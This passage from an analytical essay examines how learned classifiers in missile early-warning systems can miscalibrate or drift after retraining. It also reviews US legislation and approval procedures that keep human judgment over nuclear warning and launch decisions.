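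The inference is stronger about research priorities than about procedures, because engineers publish papers on engineering and any government would probably keep secret its rule on who must confirm an alarm. Chinese writers have also discussed the political danger. A 2021 article in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

Richter and Tom's most specific worry is about programs that fuse data from different sensors. Suppose a satellite signal is 100,000 times as likely during an attack as without one, but the radar detects nothing, a result ten times as likely without an attack. A program that combined the two would still report evidence of 10,000 to one in favour of an attack. That is correct if the satellite figure is right. If an unforeseen reflection caused the signal, the figure is badly wrong, and a rule requiring detection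 by both sensors would have prevented the alarm.

Chinese engineers could keep such a rule by running a separate program for each kind of sensor. Richter and Tom would take this as a sign of dual phenomenology, but they found few such signs. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that a US Senate draft would have sped up work on a platform that used artificial intelligence to combine warning information among missile-defence systems, but the final law left out the provision.

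### What a score of 0.9 means

A radar threshold is a level of some physical quantity, such as the signal strength that rang the bell on the Distant Early Warning Line, and engineers can calculate how often noise will reach it. A learned detector's score, like a face-match score, depends on the program that computes it, especially the examples it was trained on.

If the score is calibrated, the cost rule applies to it directly. But a detector can rank tracks very well and still give badly calibrated scores, often because of the mix of examples in its training data.

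Because missiles are rare, engineers may train a program on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks to give it enough missiles to learn from. A score of 0.9 from that program means that a missile is nine times as likely as something harmless to produce such a track. In service, where there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the probability that the track is a missile is only about 0.7%. An officer who read the score as that probability would overestimate it about 120 times. To be 90% sure, she would need a track that a missile is 10,800 times as likely to produce as something harmless.

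Engineers can correct the scores if they know what proportion of tracks are missiles, but a war changes that proportion. If missiles become 100 times as common, a track that should have scored 1% in a quiet month should score about 50%. Engineers can check the corrected scores by collecting past tracks that scored about 90% and counting how many were missiles. They cannot do the same for the probability that a missile is the start of a nuclear attack, because no missile they have tracked has ever started one.

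### Attacks that nobody has recorded

The Space Force's filter has the easier task of recognising missiles, which armies fire in large numbers in wars and tests. According to Stengel, its developers trained the filter on real data and add new weapons to the "training scenarios" as other countries build them.

Engineers still have only simulations of hundreds of intercontinental missiles rising at once, perhaps while nuclear explosions or jamming dazzle the sensors. Radar programs may have the same difficulty. A research award listed by inknowvation paid the contractor TSC to develop learned programs that reject harmless objects seen by missile-defence radars. TSC first showed that the approach was feasible on a "surrogate problem", then planned to validate it on a mixture of measured and simulated data.

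Running more simulations makes the estimate of a detector's hit rate more precise, but it doesn't make the simulator more realistic. Suppose a detector catches 99% of simulated attacks, but there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would halve the real hit rate. The expected hit rate is then about 94%, whether the engineers run a thousand simulations or a million.

A learned filter may also pick up a pattern that holds in its training data but might not hold in a real attack. If most of the real launches in the data came from known test ranges, and the features included the launch point, the filter might learn that missiles come from test ranges. It would then give a low score to a missile launched from a submarine in the open ocean. Engineers can check for such patterns by moving recorded launches to unlikely places and scoring them again, but they can only check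 for the patterns they think of.

### A new version under the old cutoff

Space Operations Command says FORGE's design allows it to add new capabilities continuously, and SciTec says it is already delivering improvements into the live system. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes a similar aim for the company's next missile interceptor, which would refine its guidance through continuous learning. Retraining a detector can change how often it misses missiles even if nobody changes the cutoff.

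The table uses invented figures to show how this could happen. Each version reduces a track to a single reading. False tracks average 0 in both versions, while missiles average 5 in the first and 5.2 in the second. The standard deviation is 1 in every case, so the second version is the better detector. Engineers trained the first on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and the second on 100 false tracks per missile, which is closer to what crews see. Each version's scores are perfectly calibrated for its own training data. In a year, the system receives 78,000 false tracks and 65 missiles, roughly the volume that Sodders reports.

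| | Version 1, cutoff 0.9 | Version 2, cutoff 0.9 | Version 2, cutoff 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missiles missed | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Missiles missed a year | about 1 | about 6 | about 1 |
| False alarms a year | 128 | 4 | 66 |

The new version of the detector is better at telling missiles from false tracks, but at the old cutoff it misses five times as many missiles. It gives nearly every doubtful track a lower score because missiles were rarer in its training data. To restore the old hit rate, someone would have to lower the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.14, which would look reckless to anyone who did not know the reason. At that cutoff, it would raise about half as many false alarms as the old version.

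A crew would probably welcome the version in the middle column, because false alarms would fall from one every three days to one a quarter. The crew would learn of the extra misses only when a radar or an ally reported a missile that the satellites had apparently not detected. British police chiefs knew that they were moving their cutoff, but here the cutoff would look unchanged in every document.

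The configuration control boards that Strategic Command described in 2011 might catch the change if they treat a retrained model as new software. The public record does not show whether they would, or whether the office that certified satellite data for strategic use would have to certify it again. As a simple check before switching, engineers can run both versions on the same recorded tracks and report the missed missiles and false alarms for each.

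Performance can also drift when nobody retrains the program, as new missiles appear and the number of tracks grows. Sodders expects more satellites and more conflicts to increase that number.

### What to hold constant

One remedy is to hold the false-alarm rate constant instead of the cutoff. Engineers recalculate the cutoff after each retraining so that the system produces, say, one false alarm a month. In the example, the first version would then detect 92% of missiles and the second 94%, so a better detector would have a higher detection rate.

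Somebody still has to set the limit on false alarms and decide what happens when harmless signals become more common. If bombing sets fire to enough fuel depots to triple the number of false tracks, keeping to one false alarm a month requires a tighter cutoff, which lowers the second version's hit rate from 94% to 91%. An annual limit would make the system less sensitive during a war. A limit set as a share of harmless signals avoids this, but crews get three times as many false alarms when they are busiest.

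Another option is to report probabilities and let each commander apply a separate standard, as Jeffrey proposed for the doctor and the vet. A calibrated probability that a track is a missile would help an officer decide whether to warn troops. A probability of nuclear attack would depend mostly on the base rate somebody had put into the program, which the officer might not know. It would be safer to report the evidence in a form people can check, such as "of the last 500 tracks like this, four were missiles", and leave the base rate to NORAD's commander.

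A detector with two cutoffs can also have an "uncertain" output, which is close to what Stengel described. Suppose the second version in the table raises an alarm above 0.9, discards tracks below 0.01 and sends the rest to the crew. The crew would receive about one false track a day, and the program would discard only 0.5% of missiles. But only about one in 60 of the uncertain tracks would be a missile, so the crew might stop taking them seriously. Someone must also decide what happens if time runs out before the crew reaches a judgment. If the rule is to stay silent, the system will miss any missile the crew is still assessing.

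A program may give a very low score to a kind of missile that was not in its training data, and the track would then not be flagged as uncertain, as one with an intermediate score would be. Catching such tracks requires a separate test of how closely a track resembles anything in the training data, with its own threshold.

### A setting for a crisis

A warning system could also have one cutoff for peacetime and another for a crisis. The idea has precedents. The 2011 instruction let a site commander drop one of the two actions needed to release a theater report, and Israel's air force made Iron Dome more sensitive before the Gaza demonstrations. The choice is far more political in strategic warning, because the right setting depends on what a foreign government is likely to do and how one's own government would respond to an alarm.

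Under the cost rule, whether the threshold should rise or fall in a crisis can depend on estimates of how likely an attack is and how harmful a false alarm would be. Suppose one adviser thinks a crisis has made an attack 100 times as likely and a false alarm ten times as harmful, because forces are on alert and leaders are frightened. The system should then accept evidence one-tenth as strong as before. If another adviser thinks an attack is only five times as likely and a false alarm 20 times as harmful, the system should require evidence four times as strong. Recordings of past tracks cannot show which adviser is right.

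Changing the setting may also affect the crisis. If a lower cutoff sends bomber crews to their aircraft more often, the other side may see the activity and raise its own readiness. An enemy who knew that the cutoff fell in a crisis could provoke one and then feed false signals to the sensors. Whoever switches to the crisis setting has to decide when to switch back, and that decision could be hard to justify if an attack followed.

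Commanders could reduce the stakes by keeping the alarm cutoff where it is and having crews review more doubtful tracks. In the example, lowering the review cutoff from 0.01 to 0.001 would send crews about three false tracks a day instead of one and cut the share of missiles discarded unseen from 0.5% to 0.1%. An extra officer on each shift could probably handle that. People outside the warning centre would receive an additional alarm only if a person had judged the track to be real.

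### Rules that stop at the launch decision

American law on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons mostly concerns the decision to fire. The main provision is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section, under which the use of AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards listed include "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The provision is entitled a "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Provisions of this kind normally create no enforceable duty.

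Section 1638 refers to weapons, messages from commanders and presidential decisions, and does not mention warning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, says the policy allows AI in early warning while people keep the final authority over nuclear use. A lawyer could still argue that the two-sensor rule is a nuclear safeguard, and that a program that weakened it would conflict with the policy.

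Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the requirement for human action to a position shared by President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, who both affirmed in November 2024 that a human should remain in the loop in nuclear decisions. This position excludes a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a president who ordered a launch after a badly calibrated program reported an attack would still satisfy it.

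The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 added little on AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' review of its nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, mentions none on the subject. The act's general provisions are more relevant to warning software. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that section 1533 requires the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Congress set no performance thresholds. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. A program for a few warning crews might have fewer, unless the people who receive its reports also count. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that some of the most consequential systems may have few users, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

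The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It would probably cover a learned classifier inside an air-defence system that can fire by itself, as Patriot can. It does not seem to cover a satellite filter that only reports missiles, because such a filter is not a weapon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so it may soon change.

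The Senate's draft for 2027 is firmer about launches and would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft also sets testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI, and creates a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If warning software counts as a covered system, these provisions could matter more to warning than the launch ban.

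None of this was law by mid-November 2026. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its own version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest over the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, dated 17 November 2026, describes the bill as still awaiting negotiation and passage.

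### Approving a change

The rules for autonomous weapons offer one model for approving changes to a warning detector. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must normally approve a weapon before formal development. The vice chairman, the under secretary for policy and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it again before the military uses it. A similar procedure for warning detectors would require a named senior official to approve each operating point.

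The obvious objection is that three senior officials could not review every update to software that changes continuously. While an update waited for approval, the old filter might miss a new missile that the updated one would catch. The current leadership is also impatient with such delays. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins".

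Officials could avoid most of the delay by approving performance limits instead of each new version. They would set a minimum hit rate for each important type of missile and a maximum false-alarm rate, measured on a fixed collection of recorded and simulated tracks. Engineers could then release any version that met both limits. In the table, a limit of 3% on missed missiles would have blocked the second version at 0.9 and allowed it at 0.14. But engineers who test against the same collection many times will gradually fit their program to it, so another office should hold and renew the collection. The Pentagon's operational test office would be a natural choice, though the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

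Secrecy is the other objection, but officials can disclose the procedure while keeping the settings secret, as with Strategic Command's release criteria. Congress has already taken a similar approach in section 1061 of the 2026 act, which requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the autonomous-weapons directive. The notice must be unclassified, but details can go in a classified annex. The department could report changes to a warning detector's approved limits in the same way, with the numbers in the annex. This would depend on the department's cooperation, and War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused to follow some congressional directions.

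Crews also need a quick way to undo a bad update. Under the instruction that Hayes analysed, a theater station that kept sending false reports because of a fault could shut off its outgoing messages until the fault was fixed. Crews would soon notice an update that raised too many alarms, but not one that discarded reports of real missiles. The Senate's proposed repository would therefore be most useful if it recorded every missile that another sensor detected but the filter scored as false.
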